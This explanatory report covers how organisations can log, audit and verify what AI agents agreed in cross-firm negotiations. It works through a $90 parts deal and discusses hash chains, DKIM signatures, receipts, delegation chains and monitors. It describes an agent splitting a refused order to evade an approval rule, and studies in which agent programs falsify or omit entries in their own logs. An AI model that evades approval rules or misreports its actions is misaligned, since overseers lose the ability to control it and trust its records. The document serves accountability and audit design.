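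## What must an organisation record to reconstruct what its agent agreed?

Firm A can't tell firm B's accountant who approved the price of $90 a unit, because nothing links its emails, chat messages and order to each other or to the manager. To avoid this, firm A has to decide before a negotiation starts what its systems will record, because nobody can later recover a detail that no system kept.

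### Five conditions

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that a record must meet for an auditor's finding to withstand a challenge.

An auditor has to be able to recover the agent's actions from the record. Nian and colleagues measure this by the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record and the fraction of necessary details recorded for those actions. Suppose firm A's log lists all three emails that its agent sent, but gives only the time of each. If an auditor also needs the recipient, the text and the outcome, the first fraction is 3/3 and the second is 1/4. The auditor could not tell from this log that the agent had agreed to pay $90.

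The record must also cover the whole run, including failed attempts. Suppose firm A requires the manager's approval for any order above $50,000. Its agent tries to order 1,000 units for $90,000, the purchasing system refuses, and the agent then places two orders of 500 units for $45,000 each. A log of successful orders would contain only two ordinary purchases, but an auditor who also saw the refused order would suspect the agent of working around the rule.

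Policy has to be checkable, meaning that someone can apply a written rule to the record and get an answer. Nian and colleagues consider only rules that software can apply, such as the $50,000 limit, so their scheme does not cover an instruction to "get a fair price".

The record must show who was responsible for an action. Firm B received the order from firm A's purchasing system, which placed it because the agent had marked the purchase as approved, and the agent acted under a permission from the manager. Nian and colleagues count an action as fully attributed only if the record contains every link in that chain. Firm B's accountant has a record of only the first link, the order from firm A's purchasing system.

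Finally, the evidence needs protection, which Nian and colleagues grade from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text it was computed from. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it. The other four conditions depend on this one, since an approval is weak evidence if somebody could have added it later.

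### What to keep for each message

The conditions are general, so firm A has to turn them into fields for email, chat and webhooks.

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Email: message ID, and the ID of the message it answers | Putting the six emails in order |
| Chat: channel ID, timestamp and account ID | Finding one post, whatever display name its sender used |
| Webhook: delivery ID and hash of the body | Telling a repeated request from a second order, and detecting changed values |
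| Run number and deal number | Joining entries from different channels |
| Grant, meaning the recorded permission the agent acted under | Checking its authority and limits |
| Model version and instruction version | Knowing what was running at the time |
| Text as received | Reading what the agent read |
| Approval: who, when and for what terms | Applying rules that need a person's consent |
| Outcome, including refusals and errors | Separating attempts from completed actions |

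Firm A needs a deal number as well as a run number because each new email can start a new run of the agent.

The software should save a copy of the text on receipt, because people can later edit chat posts and linked documents, such as the rules that the agent Ash followed. It should save a new copy of a linked document each time the agent opens it.

An email may have been saved without being in the model's context when it made a decision. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording the source and hash of each piece of text that enters the context. It also proposes recording which identifiers and fixed instructions are kept or dropped when software condenses a long history to save space. If firm A's agent exceeded its limit because the software had dropped the instruction setting that limit, an auditor could then find the cause.

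A log entry can contain a hash of an email and point to a copy stored elsewhere, rather than hold the full text. In one system that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, each hash-chained entry took 512 bytes. At that size, 1,000 entries would take up about half a megabyte, plus the space for the full texts.

The software should record each event as it happens, rather than piece the record together once the work is finished. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance guidance calls for this, along with the name of the person who authorised the action and the result of any policy check.

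Suppose firm A has adopted the $50,000 rule and requires the manager's approval before its agent accepts a price. Grant g-17 allows the agent to buy up to 1,000 units at no more than $100 each. Firm A's log of the deal could look like this, with the deal number, model version and instruction version left out because they are the same in every entry:

| Time | Run | Event | Identifier | Content | Authority | Outcome |
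|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | r-1 | Email received | b-301 | 1,000 units at $98 | | Read |
| 09:02:55 | r-1 | Email sent | a-611, answers b-301 | Offer of $84 | g-17 | Delivered |
| 09:40:18 | r-2 | Email received | b-302, answers a-611 | Offer of $94 | | Read |
| 09:41:02 | r-2 | Email sent | a-612, answers b-302 | Offer of $88 | g-17 | Delivered |
| 10:15:30 | r-3 | Email received | b-303, answers a-612 | Offer of $90 | | Read |
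| 10:15:58 | r-3 | Approval requested | ap-9 | 1,000 units at $90 from firm B | g-17 | Waiting |
| 10:32:41 | r-3 | Approval given | ap-9 | Same terms | Purchasing manager | Approved |
| 10:32:50 | r-4 | Email sent | a-613, answers b-303 | $90 accepted | g-17, ap-9 | Delivered |
| 10:34:05 | r-5 | Chat post received | Channel C-4, 10:34:04.118 | "1,000 units at $90, as agreed?" | | Read |
| 10:34:20 | r-5 | Chat post sent | Channel C-4, 10:34:20.402 | "Confirmed" | g-17, ap-9 | Posted |
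| 10:34:31 | r-5 | Webhook sent | d-77, body hash 5e1c… | Item, 1,000 units, $90 | g-17, ap-9 | Accepted by firm B's server |

With this log, firm A can answer the accountant in minutes. The log links delivery d-77 to approval ap-9, which the purchasing manager gave nine seconds before her agent accepted the price by email. If she had approved the deal only after that email, it would have been too late to stop the agent from accepting.

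The log doesn't show why the agent went from $88 to $90. It does record the versions, so the IT team could give the same messages to the same model again, if the provider still offers it. That would show what the agent tends to do in that situation, but not why it did so that morning. Firm A also has to restrict access to the log, because the grant contains the $100 limit that its agent was trying to keep from firm B.

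### One missing field

If firm A's software had no field for approvals, the log would lose the two approval entries and every mention of ap-9. It would still have nine entries and every word the agents exchanged, but an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent followed the $50,000 rule, because the manager might have approved the purchase in person or might never have heard of it.

Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable, a third possible result alongside "comply" and "violate". They prove that an auditor can decide a rule only if *F* ⊆ *R*, where *F* is the set of fields the rule needs and *R* is the set of all fields the log preserves about the steps that could help decide it. If even one needed field is missing from the record of every relevant step, the rule is undecidable. Firm A could therefore log ten thousand more messages without an approval field, and an auditor still couldn't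 decide the rule.

By contrast, if the software reliably fills in the approval field, an entry of "none" shows that nobody approved the order and that the agent broke the rule.

Nian and colleagues admit that the proposition isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of a needed field. It also needs some care when a rule has several parts. Suppose one rule says that the price must be at most $100 and that the manager must approve. An order at $105 breaks that rule whether or not the log has an approval field, so the missing field leaves only some cases undecidable. Firm A can avoid this by writing two rules. The proposition is still useful before the agent starts work, because somebody at firm A can list the fields each rule needs and check whether the log has a place for them.

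### How common such records are, and what they cost

Nian and colleagues rely on an automatic scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that a project with such gaps is also unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they have no direct count of agents that keep a good record.

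The connection is loose, because a program can have an unsafe tool and still log every call to it. The count may also include many false alarms. A later version of the same scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw and classified 615 of them as likely false positives. For the six projects, the scanner put 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. The count is therefore weak evidence that many agent projects keep poor records, though they probably do.

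The evidence on delay is better. Aegis, a tool from the same research group, intercepts each action an agent requests and checks it against the operator's rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Across 1,000 requests, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of them it was at most 23.1 milliseconds. Firm A would not notice this, because a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond and the manager in the sample log took almost 17 minutes.

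Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers picked, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless requests (1.2%). It records which program made a request but not the full chain back to the principal, so firm A would still have to record the grant and the approval.

If the logs are gone, an investigator may still be able to work out which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the model generates it, which someone with the key can look for later. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent and recovered the order in which agents followed each other in the text with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95.

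When the researchers removed every agent identifier, attribution to the right agent fell sharply, to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this looks poor unless the measure is stricter than simple accuracy. It probably is, because the other methods scored well below chance. The signal also has to be in the text from the start, and it can't show whether a manager approved $90. Nian and colleagues don't regard recovery as a substitute for logging.

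All three tools come from their own group, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

The agent's own software writes the sample log, a weakness that more fields wouldn't fix. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends.

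Zhao first narrows the claim to one that records could settle. For every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person must have already approved a grant naming its recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent logs what it sends, an authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, logs every message.

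| Email | Agent's log | The other two logs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names a grant | A person approved a grant for that recipient and file, and the gateway delivered the same file | Followed the rule |
| Second | A user clicked to confirm in the agent's own chat window | The gateway delivered it, but the complete grant log contains no matching grant | Broke the rule |
| Third | Names no grant | The grant log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
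| Fourth | No entry | The gateway shows it leaving from the agent's account, and there is no matching grant | Undecidable |

Someone who read only the agent's log would probably conclude that a person had approved the second email, and wouldn't know that the fourth existed. Zhao leaves open whether the agent sent the fourth, because somebody else might have used its account. The firm could prevent this doubt by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

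The second email is enough to refute the firm's claim if the grant log is complete. To support the claim, an auditor would need to match every email to a grant, but the agent's log can't show that it lists every email. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with grants. In the other, it also sent a third without a grant and left it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so nobody can tell from it whether the claim is true.

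Zhao constructed these records for teaching and ran no agent. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested real agent programs that write and repair code. They made one program, aider, falsify its own log in 28 runs. In half of them it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The log's hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a second log, outside the program, of everything that passed between it and the model, and comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsifications.

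Logs can also be wrong without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding program, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and asked for another, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log was missing requests the model had made, for this or a similar reason. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with the outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, though they looked as orderly as the rest. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

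Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect an altered log. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, then showed readers the altered and original versions and asked whether each had been changed. The model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

Comparing a log with the outside record worked much better. In a set of runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on the 84 clean logs. The rules needed refining first. In an earlier set of runs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs when it allowed only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand.

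Dai and colleagues also report that none of 16 agent frameworks keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a second model gave the same answer for 15 of the 16. People checked some of the audit's other judgments but not these. The experiments covered coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so they don't measure how often an email agent's log is wrong.

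Firm A already has most of the second records it needs. Its mail gateway should show three outgoing emails with the identifiers a-611, a-612 and a-613, the chat platform should have the "Confirmed" post, and the purchasing system should have delivery d-77. Someone should compare these records with the agent's log to find any emails that are missing from the log, and any in the log that may never have left the firm. The model provider may also have copies of what the model read and wrote, but Firm A would have to ask for them before the provider deletes them. In Dai and colleagues' study, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set matched the outside record exactly.

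Zhao assumes that the team running the agent can't alter the gateway's log. At firm A, one IT team runs both the agent and the gateway, so it should send a copy of the log to somebody outside the team, such as the finance department. The gateway records only what passes through it, so if the agents used spreadsheet comments, firm A would need a record from the spreadsheet service. Firm A controls all of its own records, so they may not convince firm B.

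### What a hash chain can detect

A hash chain protects entries after someone has written them. For entry number *i*,

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and *H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The first entry uses a fixed starting value because it has no predecessor.

Suppose somebody changes the $90 offer in the fifth entry of firm A's log to $95. Recomputing *h*₅ then gives a different hash from the stored one. If the person replaces *h*₅ as well, the sixth entry's stored hash no longer matches, because it was computed from the old *h*₅. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small program that checks a log this way and reports the first entry that doesn't match. The same check detects whether entries have been deleted from the middle or reordered.

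A person who controls the storage can also recompute every hash from the fifth entry to the end, so that the altered log passes the check. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging system built on such a chain, acknowledges this weakness and leaves the remedy to future work. The remedy is to deposit the latest hash regularly with an outside party, which can be as simple as emailing it to an auditor every evening. The deposited hash also exposes someone who cuts entries off the end, which the check alone would miss because the shortened chain is still valid.

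A signature adds little if the person rewriting the log also has the signing key. Firm A also cannot make an old log reliable by signing it today, because the signature does not reveal changes that someone made earlier.

A hash chain also can't reveal that an event was never recorded. If the agent's software doesn't record the "Confirmed" post, the chain links the manager's approval, the acceptance email, firm B's question and the webhook with no visible gap. Storing the hashes elsewhere doesn't help, because the missing post was never hashed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which stores its hashes on a blockchain, states that completeness isn't one of its goals. Nor can a hash chain detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, as in Dai and colleagues' 28 runs. If a vendor offers firm A a "tamper-proof log", firm A should ask which other system would reveal a missing entry.

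### A proposed common format

If every vendor's log looks different, an auditor has to learn a new format for each agent. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual proposal and has not been adopted as a standard. The IETF's status page for the first version, from March 2026, lists a single author and no publication stream. The second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it.

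The draft requires 12 fields in every entry, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action, its outcome, and the hash of the previous entry. One field, added in Sharif's second version, records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Under the first version, a log could follow the format without showing that anyone had checked an action before it happened. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft now requires one entry before the agent sends a message, moves money or delegates work to another agent, and a second entry afterwards to record the result.

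The second version also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log for agents with a verified identity. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out. That holds if an outsider runs the gateway, but firm A's own IT team might have a reason to hide an embarrassing order.

Firm A couldn't reconstruct its deal from the 12 fields alone. None is specifically for a grant, an approver or an email's message ID, and the model's name is optional. A log could follow the format and still not show whether the deal followed the $50,000 rule. But firm A could add what it needs in the format's open field for details of each action.

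To protect privacy, the draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. Entries contain only hashes, so a firm that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system. If firm A's mailbox deleted the six emails after 90 days, an auditor would have only the hashes, which can verify a copy of an email but can't be turned back into its text. Hashing protects privacy less well when messages are short and predictable. Anyone who knew the format of the order could compute the hash for every price from $80 to $100 and see which one matched the log.

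Other drafts cover some of the same ground. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also an individual draft, proposes a design for recording how agents delegate work. Another IETF draft argues that an independent party should keep the evidence, since an operator can alter its own logs. An IETF working group has taken up AIMS, a broader draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records. According to Zhao, the minimum fields in AIMS include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that firm A's agent sent an email, but not that the email went to firm B.

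## How can records be matched when the agents belong to different organisations?

Suppose firm B invoices firm A for $92,000 instead of $90,000. Firm A's log has a final price of $90 a unit, firm B's log has $92, and the hash chain in each log verifies. A program at one of the firms may have copied a number wrongly, or somebody may have rewritten a log and recomputed its hashes. An arbitrator who has only the two logs can't tell what happened, since each firm wrote its own. She needs evidence held by one firm that only the other firm could have produced.

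### What each channel can prove

Email comes closest to providing such evidence. Business mail servers usually add a DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) signature. Firm B's server computes a hash of the email, signs the hash with a private key and puts the signature in the message's header. Anyone who receives the email can get the matching public key from firm B's domain and check that nobody has changed the signed text.

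The arbitrator should ask firm A for firm B's last offer, b-303. If firm A kept the complete message with its header, and the $90 version verifies, then firm B's mail system signed an offer of $90. Firm A couldn't have produced that signature. Firm B's own copy, with a price of $92, is much weaker evidence even if it verifies, because firm B controls the key and could have signed a new version that morning. For the same reason, firm B can't use its own emails to show that firm A accepted $92. It would need an acceptance that includes that price and has a valid signature from firm A's domain.

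The signature identifies only a domain. The standard *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) lets a domain's owner claim "some responsibility" for a message, and the signer need not be the author. The signature on b-303 would look the same if an employee or an intruder had written the email, and it doesn't show that the writer had permission to offer $90. The standard allows a separate key for an individual user, so firm B could give its agent one, but firm A would have to trust firm B about who uses it.

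A DKIM signature can also cover only part of a message, so the arbitrator has to check that the price is in the signed part. She may be too late to check the signature at all, because a domain that changes its keys normally removes the old public key after a transition period. The key for b-303 may be gone six months later. Crocker and colleagues state that archiving is "not a design goal" of DKIM. Firm A can save the key on the day the email arrives, preferably with an outside party who can confirm where the key came from.

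Engineers are working on DKIM2, a successor to DKIM. The latest working-group draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), is dated 1 November 2026 and is not yet a standard. A January version by Clayton and colleagues extended the signature to cover details of the message's transmission and allowed a domain to record that it had handled the message. An arbitrator could use this to learn more about the route b-303 took, but it would still identify domains rather than agents.

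The webhook is much weaker evidence, because both firms have the secret that protects it. Firm A's system computes a code

*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*),

where *k* is the shared secret, *m* is the content of the request and MAC is a standard function for such codes. Firm B's server repeats the calculation. If the codes match, firm B knows that firm A sent the request, because only the two firms have *k* and firm B knows it didn't write the request itself. The arbitrator doesn't know that. Firm B could write a request for $92 today and compute a valid code for it, and firm A could do the same for $90. The hash of the request in firm A's log doesn't help either, since firm A wrote the log.

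Firm A could instead sign its webhooks with a private key and give firm B only the public key. A validly signed request for $92 would then have to come from firm A's system. A technical standard for signing web requests this way already exists.

The chat channel's value as evidence depends on the platform and on both firms' settings. Firm A's agent replied only "Confirmed", so if firm B changed its own post from $90 to $92 without keeping the edit history, an export would show firm A confirming $92. Slack has no stake in the price, so its records would be good evidence if they still included the original post. An export held by one firm is weaker evidence because that firm could edit the file. Firm A can avoid most of this problem by having its agent repeat the terms, as in "Confirmed, 1,000 units at $90", since firm B can't edit firm A's post.

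### Tying an acceptance to one offer

An acceptance that doesn't identify the offer it answers leaves room for this kind of dispute. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, propose that each reply contain a hash of the exact message it answers. In simplified form, an offer *o*, an acceptance *a* and a confirmation *c* prove a commitment only if

*a* contains *H*(*o*) and *c* contains *H*(*a*),

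and if the signatures, the parties and the evidence of authority also check out. If firm A's signed acceptance contains the hash of a $90 offer, firm B can't later substitute a $92 offer, because its hash would be different. Firm A gets equivalent protection from firm B's signed confirmation.

Firms could do this in ordinary email. Firm A's agent would put the hash of b-303 in its acceptance, and firm B's agent would put the hash of that acceptance in its reply. DKIM would then sign both messages, though the signatures would have to cover the hashes.

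Records can also disagree because a message is late. In Eberhardt and Habiba's main example, an airline accepts a hotel's offer of 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each and sets aside 72,000 dirhams. The deadline passes and no confirmation has arrived. The hotel may have confirmed in time and its message may still be on the way, so the airline can't treat the silence as a refusal. It has to keep the money reserved until it receives either a confirmation or a record that the hotel has closed the offer. This prevents the airline from spending the same money twice, but the money could stay reserved for a long time if the connection fails.

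Eberhardt and Habiba of IBM built the part of their system that carries agents' messages and ran it in a test environment. The controls on spending and authority exist only as a design, which they checked with a small computer model. They report no real transaction, so it isn't yet known whether firms would find this easier than keeping good records of ordinary messages. They also point out that a valid signature shows which account signed, but not that the account holder may bind the firm.

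### Who signed, and with what authority

Other proposals try to supply the missing evidence. They answer different questions, and only some would settle the $2,000 dispute.

| Remedy | What the arbitrator could establish | Would it settle the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent signed a message | Only if the signed message contains or identifies the price |
| Delegation chain | Whether the agent had permission | No, because $90 and $92 are both below firm A's $100 limit |
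| Signed receipt | What the other firm received | Yes, if the receipt identifies the exact order |
| Signed payment mandate | What purchase the parties authorised | Yes, if the firms paid this way |

An agent identity gives the agent its own key and a credential that links it to its operator. A delegation chain adds the permissions. The purchasing manager signs grant g-17 for her agent, and if that agent passes part of the job to another, it signs a second grant. Each grant must stay within the one before it:

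*S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ *S*₃ …,

where *S*ᵢ is the set of actions that grant number *i* allows. If the manager allows purchases up to $100 a unit, no later grant in the chain can allow $105.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a four-layer research design. An identity card binds an agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs, and each of the four has its own signature. Someone who took over firm B's installation therefore couldn't pass off different code as the approved version. Before two agents deal with each other, each checks the other's card and a signed list of what it can do. Permissions can only narrow on the way from the developer to the running agent. The agent's actions go into a hash chain, signed with a key kept in a protected part of the system.

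With InterSAGE, firm B could show that a particular agent at firm A had signed an acceptance and had permission to do so. The signed log would be less useful in the dispute because it would still be firm A's own account. Zou and colleagues compare InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts and conclude that only InterSAGE covers all four layers, which they chose themselves. They call the work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs, performance tests and experience from real use to later publications.

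Parts of this already exist commercially. For example, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud offer identity services for agents. But firm A and firm B would still have to agree on whose credentials to trust, and an email from firm B's agent doesn't carry such a credential unless someone adds one.

### Receipts from the other side

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a design called Sello, in which the recipient of a message signs a receipt for it, because the sender's own record of delivery wouldn't convince anyone. When firm B's order system received the webhook, it would hash the request, put the hash in a receipt and encrypt the receipt so that only firm A could read it. It would then sign the receipt and post it to a public log that independent witnesses countersign. Firm A could collect the receipt without relying on its own agent or IT team.

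If firm A's saved request for $90 matched the hash in firm B's receipt, the arbitrator would know that firm B had received an order at $90. The receipt doesn't have to contain the request's text. *Agent-OSI (2026)*, which proposes an architecture for agent communication, points out that a receipt must refer to one specific quote and request. Otherwise, somebody could reuse it for a different order.

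Figuera treats the receiving service as a witness independent of the agent's operator. In a sale, though, the receiver, firm B, is the other party and gains from a higher price. Its receipt is still useful because firm B has to sign before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. Firm A's software should check the hash immediately, so that the firms can correct the order before the parts ship.

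Firm B needs protection too, so each side should hold something the other has signed. A project called Signet already has both sides sign for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and marks Signet "no" for signing by the receiver, although he describes its receiving server as signing responses. He may still be right that no rival has all four features he wants, but Signet looks closer to Sello than his table suggests.

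Receipts can also be missing or false. If the two agents agreed the price in a spreadsheet comment, a receiving service might not issue a receipt. A dishonest service could sign a false one. A log could also return only ten of twenty genuine receipts, and those ten would still pass every check. Figuera suggests posting receipts to several logs so that no single log can hide them.

The largest obstacle is that a service gains little by issuing receipts for someone else's benefit. Figuera describes Sello's adoption in 2026 as zero.

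### Signed payments

Payments offer a more immediate reason to sign. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions called mandates. An intent mandate sets out what an agent may buy, and a cart mandate identifies a particular purchase. The merchant signs the checkout it offers, and in a dispute the parties bring the mandates and receipts together.

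If firm A had bought its parts this way, firm B would have signed a checkout for 1,000 units at $90. Its invoice for $92,000 would contradict the terms it had signed, and firm A would have a strong case.

But the signatures wouldn't show whether the cart matched the manager's request. They could all be valid even if the agent had ordered boxes instead of single parts. AP2 also works only with merchants that have adopted it. In the running example, firm A places its order by webhook and pays an invoice later, so there would be no mandates to examine. Card networks have started to identify agents and record what a shopper authorised, which helps with card purchases but not with an order agreed by email and paid by invoice.

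### One trail through two firms

The arbitrator also has to find the records that belong to the same deal. Firm A's deal number is useless in firm B's system unless firm B has stored it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz address this in the second version of their IETF draft, dated 7 September 2026. Each participant records its own actions and passes on a shared trace number, along with the number of the event that led to the current one. An auditor could follow these numbers from the manager's instruction to the order. The draft proposes four types of record:

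| Type of record | Example from the deal |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The manager's approval, and the agents' emails |
| Action | The webhook that places the order |
| Delegation | Grant g-17, from the manager to her agent |
| Authorisation transition | The agent gaining permission to accept $90 |

An auditor at either firm should be able to understand a delegation record without access to the other firm's systems. In one of the draft's examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three agents were involved, one each for the user, a booking agency and an airline. With linked records, the user could find out which agent went wrong and whom to ask for a refund.

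The second version also lets each agent send its records to the other's store over the connection they already use. If firm B's system recorded $92, firm A would have that record within moments and could compare it with its own. The firms might then notice the discrepancy the same morning, before firm B shipped anything. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their records for checks after the event and leave live use out of scope, but a simple comparison of prices wouldn't need any extra information. They warn that exchanging records this way requires more trust in each agent's operator than using an independent store would.

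The draft fits webhooks better than email because it suggests carrying the trace number in web request headers or access tokens, though even the field names in its examples are placeholders. An email could carry the number in a header or the subject line, and a chat post would need some other place for it, but the firms would have to agree on where to look.

Somebody also has to issue the trace number and make sure everyone uses it. One proposed rule makes this the responsibility of whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to several agents and passes results between them. That rule would have been easy to apply in Project Deal, where Anthropic ran the software that chose which agent acted next.

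Two firms that only exchange email have no such layer between them. Each firm's software directs only its own agent. The mail providers deliver messages but don't manage the deal, and a model provider that serves both agents doesn't coordinate them. Each of these organisations could reasonably conclude that the rule applies to someone else. For email, it would make more sense for the firm that sends the first message to issue the number and for the other firm to copy it into its replies. Each firm would be responsible for its own records.

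The firms would have to put this in a contract, because neither can configure the other's software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* recommends that contracts or platform terms also name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for valuable deals. Firm A and firm B could agree, for example, that an email with a valid signature from the other side outweighs either firm's log. The technical designs mostly lack such rules at present, and *Agent-OSI* describes disputes between agents as "especially under-specified".

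### Secrets, personal data, cost and bargaining power

Firms have good reasons not to share all their records with each other. If firm A sent grant g-17 to firm B as proof of authority, it would reveal its $100 limit. The manager could instead sign a separate approval for 1,000 units at $90 from firm B, which would prove that the purchase is authorised without revealing the limit. Eberhardt and Habiba use this approach for their airline's budget. Firm A could also send a cryptographic proof that the price is within its limit, without disclosing the limit.

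Kühlewind and Birkholz warn in their draft that records linked by a trace number can reveal the rough size of a workflow, who took part earlier and how the steps fit together. Firm B might learn, for example, that firm A had asked two other suppliers for quotes, or that it had asked nobody else. They suggest replacing the earlier part of the chain with an opaque identifier when a message leaves firm A, so that only firm A could connect that identifier to the rest of the chain.

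Eberhardt and Habiba examined how much firms could safely share when an airline needs 300 rooms from three competing hotels. Each hotel may see only its own offers and replies, while the airline keeps a private record that links all three deals. They found that the supposedly shared record is actually three two-party records, which only the airline can combine.

A two-party record is enough for firm A and firm B. It contains offers and acceptances that both firms have already seen, so trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse receipts for those messages, though a strong reason to refuse access to a whole log. The record would be less useful for finding price coordination, because an investigator would need records from several deals, and none of the buyer's records would include messages between sellers' agents.

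Emails and approvals contain names and sometimes much more personal data, which needs extra care. Kühlewind and Birkholz want public logs to accept a hash in place of the content, but a log entry would still reveal that an interaction took place and when. Dangol's metadata study found that patterns of contact can reveal a routine without the text of any messages. A public entry is also hard to take back because other people may have copied it.

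Two firms can avoid this problem by exchanging receipts privately and depositing only a daily hash with an outside party. If they deposited nothing, they could agree to rewrite both sets of records, which would matter to a tax inspector though not in a dispute between the two firms.

Receipts take little computing time and storage. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt took up 467 bytes, so receipts for all 11 entries in firm A's sample log would need about five kilobytes. The times exclude submitting a receipt to a public log over the network.

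The larger burden is people's time. Someone has to protect the keys, replace them when staff or suppliers change, and agree with every trading partner on what each field means. Eberhardt and Habiba note that earlier standards for business messages didn't remove the work of connecting partners. A firm with three suppliers and small orders might reasonably just keep complete emails. For a firm whose agents close thousands of deals a year, a few disputes over $2,000 could cost more than the extra work.

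The hardest objection to answer is that the organisations may have unequal bargaining power. A dominant supplier can refuse to sign receipts, or offer a contract that makes its own log conclusive. A small buyer may have to accept because nobody else sells the part it needs. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help when a service refuses to record what happened, or when everyone involved colludes.

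The small buyer can still get useful evidence by email, unless the contract rules it out. Its agent can write "Please confirm 1,000 units at $90" and place the order only after receiving a reply that repeats the price. The supplier's mail server will probably sign that reply, even if the supplier has never agreed to an audit scheme.

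## Who can read the messages in time to act on them?

Firm A's purchasing manager needs to hear about a bad deal before her agent accepts it. Email and chat deliver messages within seconds, so only a monitor that holds each outgoing message until it has checked it can stop the agent's "Confirmed" from reaching firm B. A monitor that raises an alarm afterwards is still useful because firm A may be able to cancel the order before firm B ships the parts.

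### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it sees | When it can act | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading samples | The full text of a few messages | Hours or days later | Rare events |
| Fixed rules | Labelled values and known patterns, such as a price above $100 | Before the message leaves | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Models that read transcripts | The text, the agent's earlier actions and sometimes its reasoning | Before the message leaves, if the firm accepts a delay | False claims that only outside evidence can expose |
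| Network-level watching | Who contacts whom, when and how often | Once a pattern has formed | A single harmful message |

Suppose a large company's agents handle 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are harmful. People who read a random 1% of the messages, or 1,000 a day, will come across a harmful one every ten days on average, and they still have to recognise it. Sampling is much better at finding common problems. If the agents revealed price limits in 2% of their messages, the same sample would contain about 20 cases on the first day.

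Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a prototype that checks the actions agents propose against a list of permissions. In 25 runs of a supply-chain scenario, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could see tools they had no permission to use. They proposed 86 forbidden actions, and the software refused all of them. Luo and Leon-Garcia don't present this as a security test, and a permission check can hardly fail on an action routed through it. But no list of permissions would stop firm A's agent from writing "we need these by Friday or the line stops", from which firm B can infer that it can charge more.

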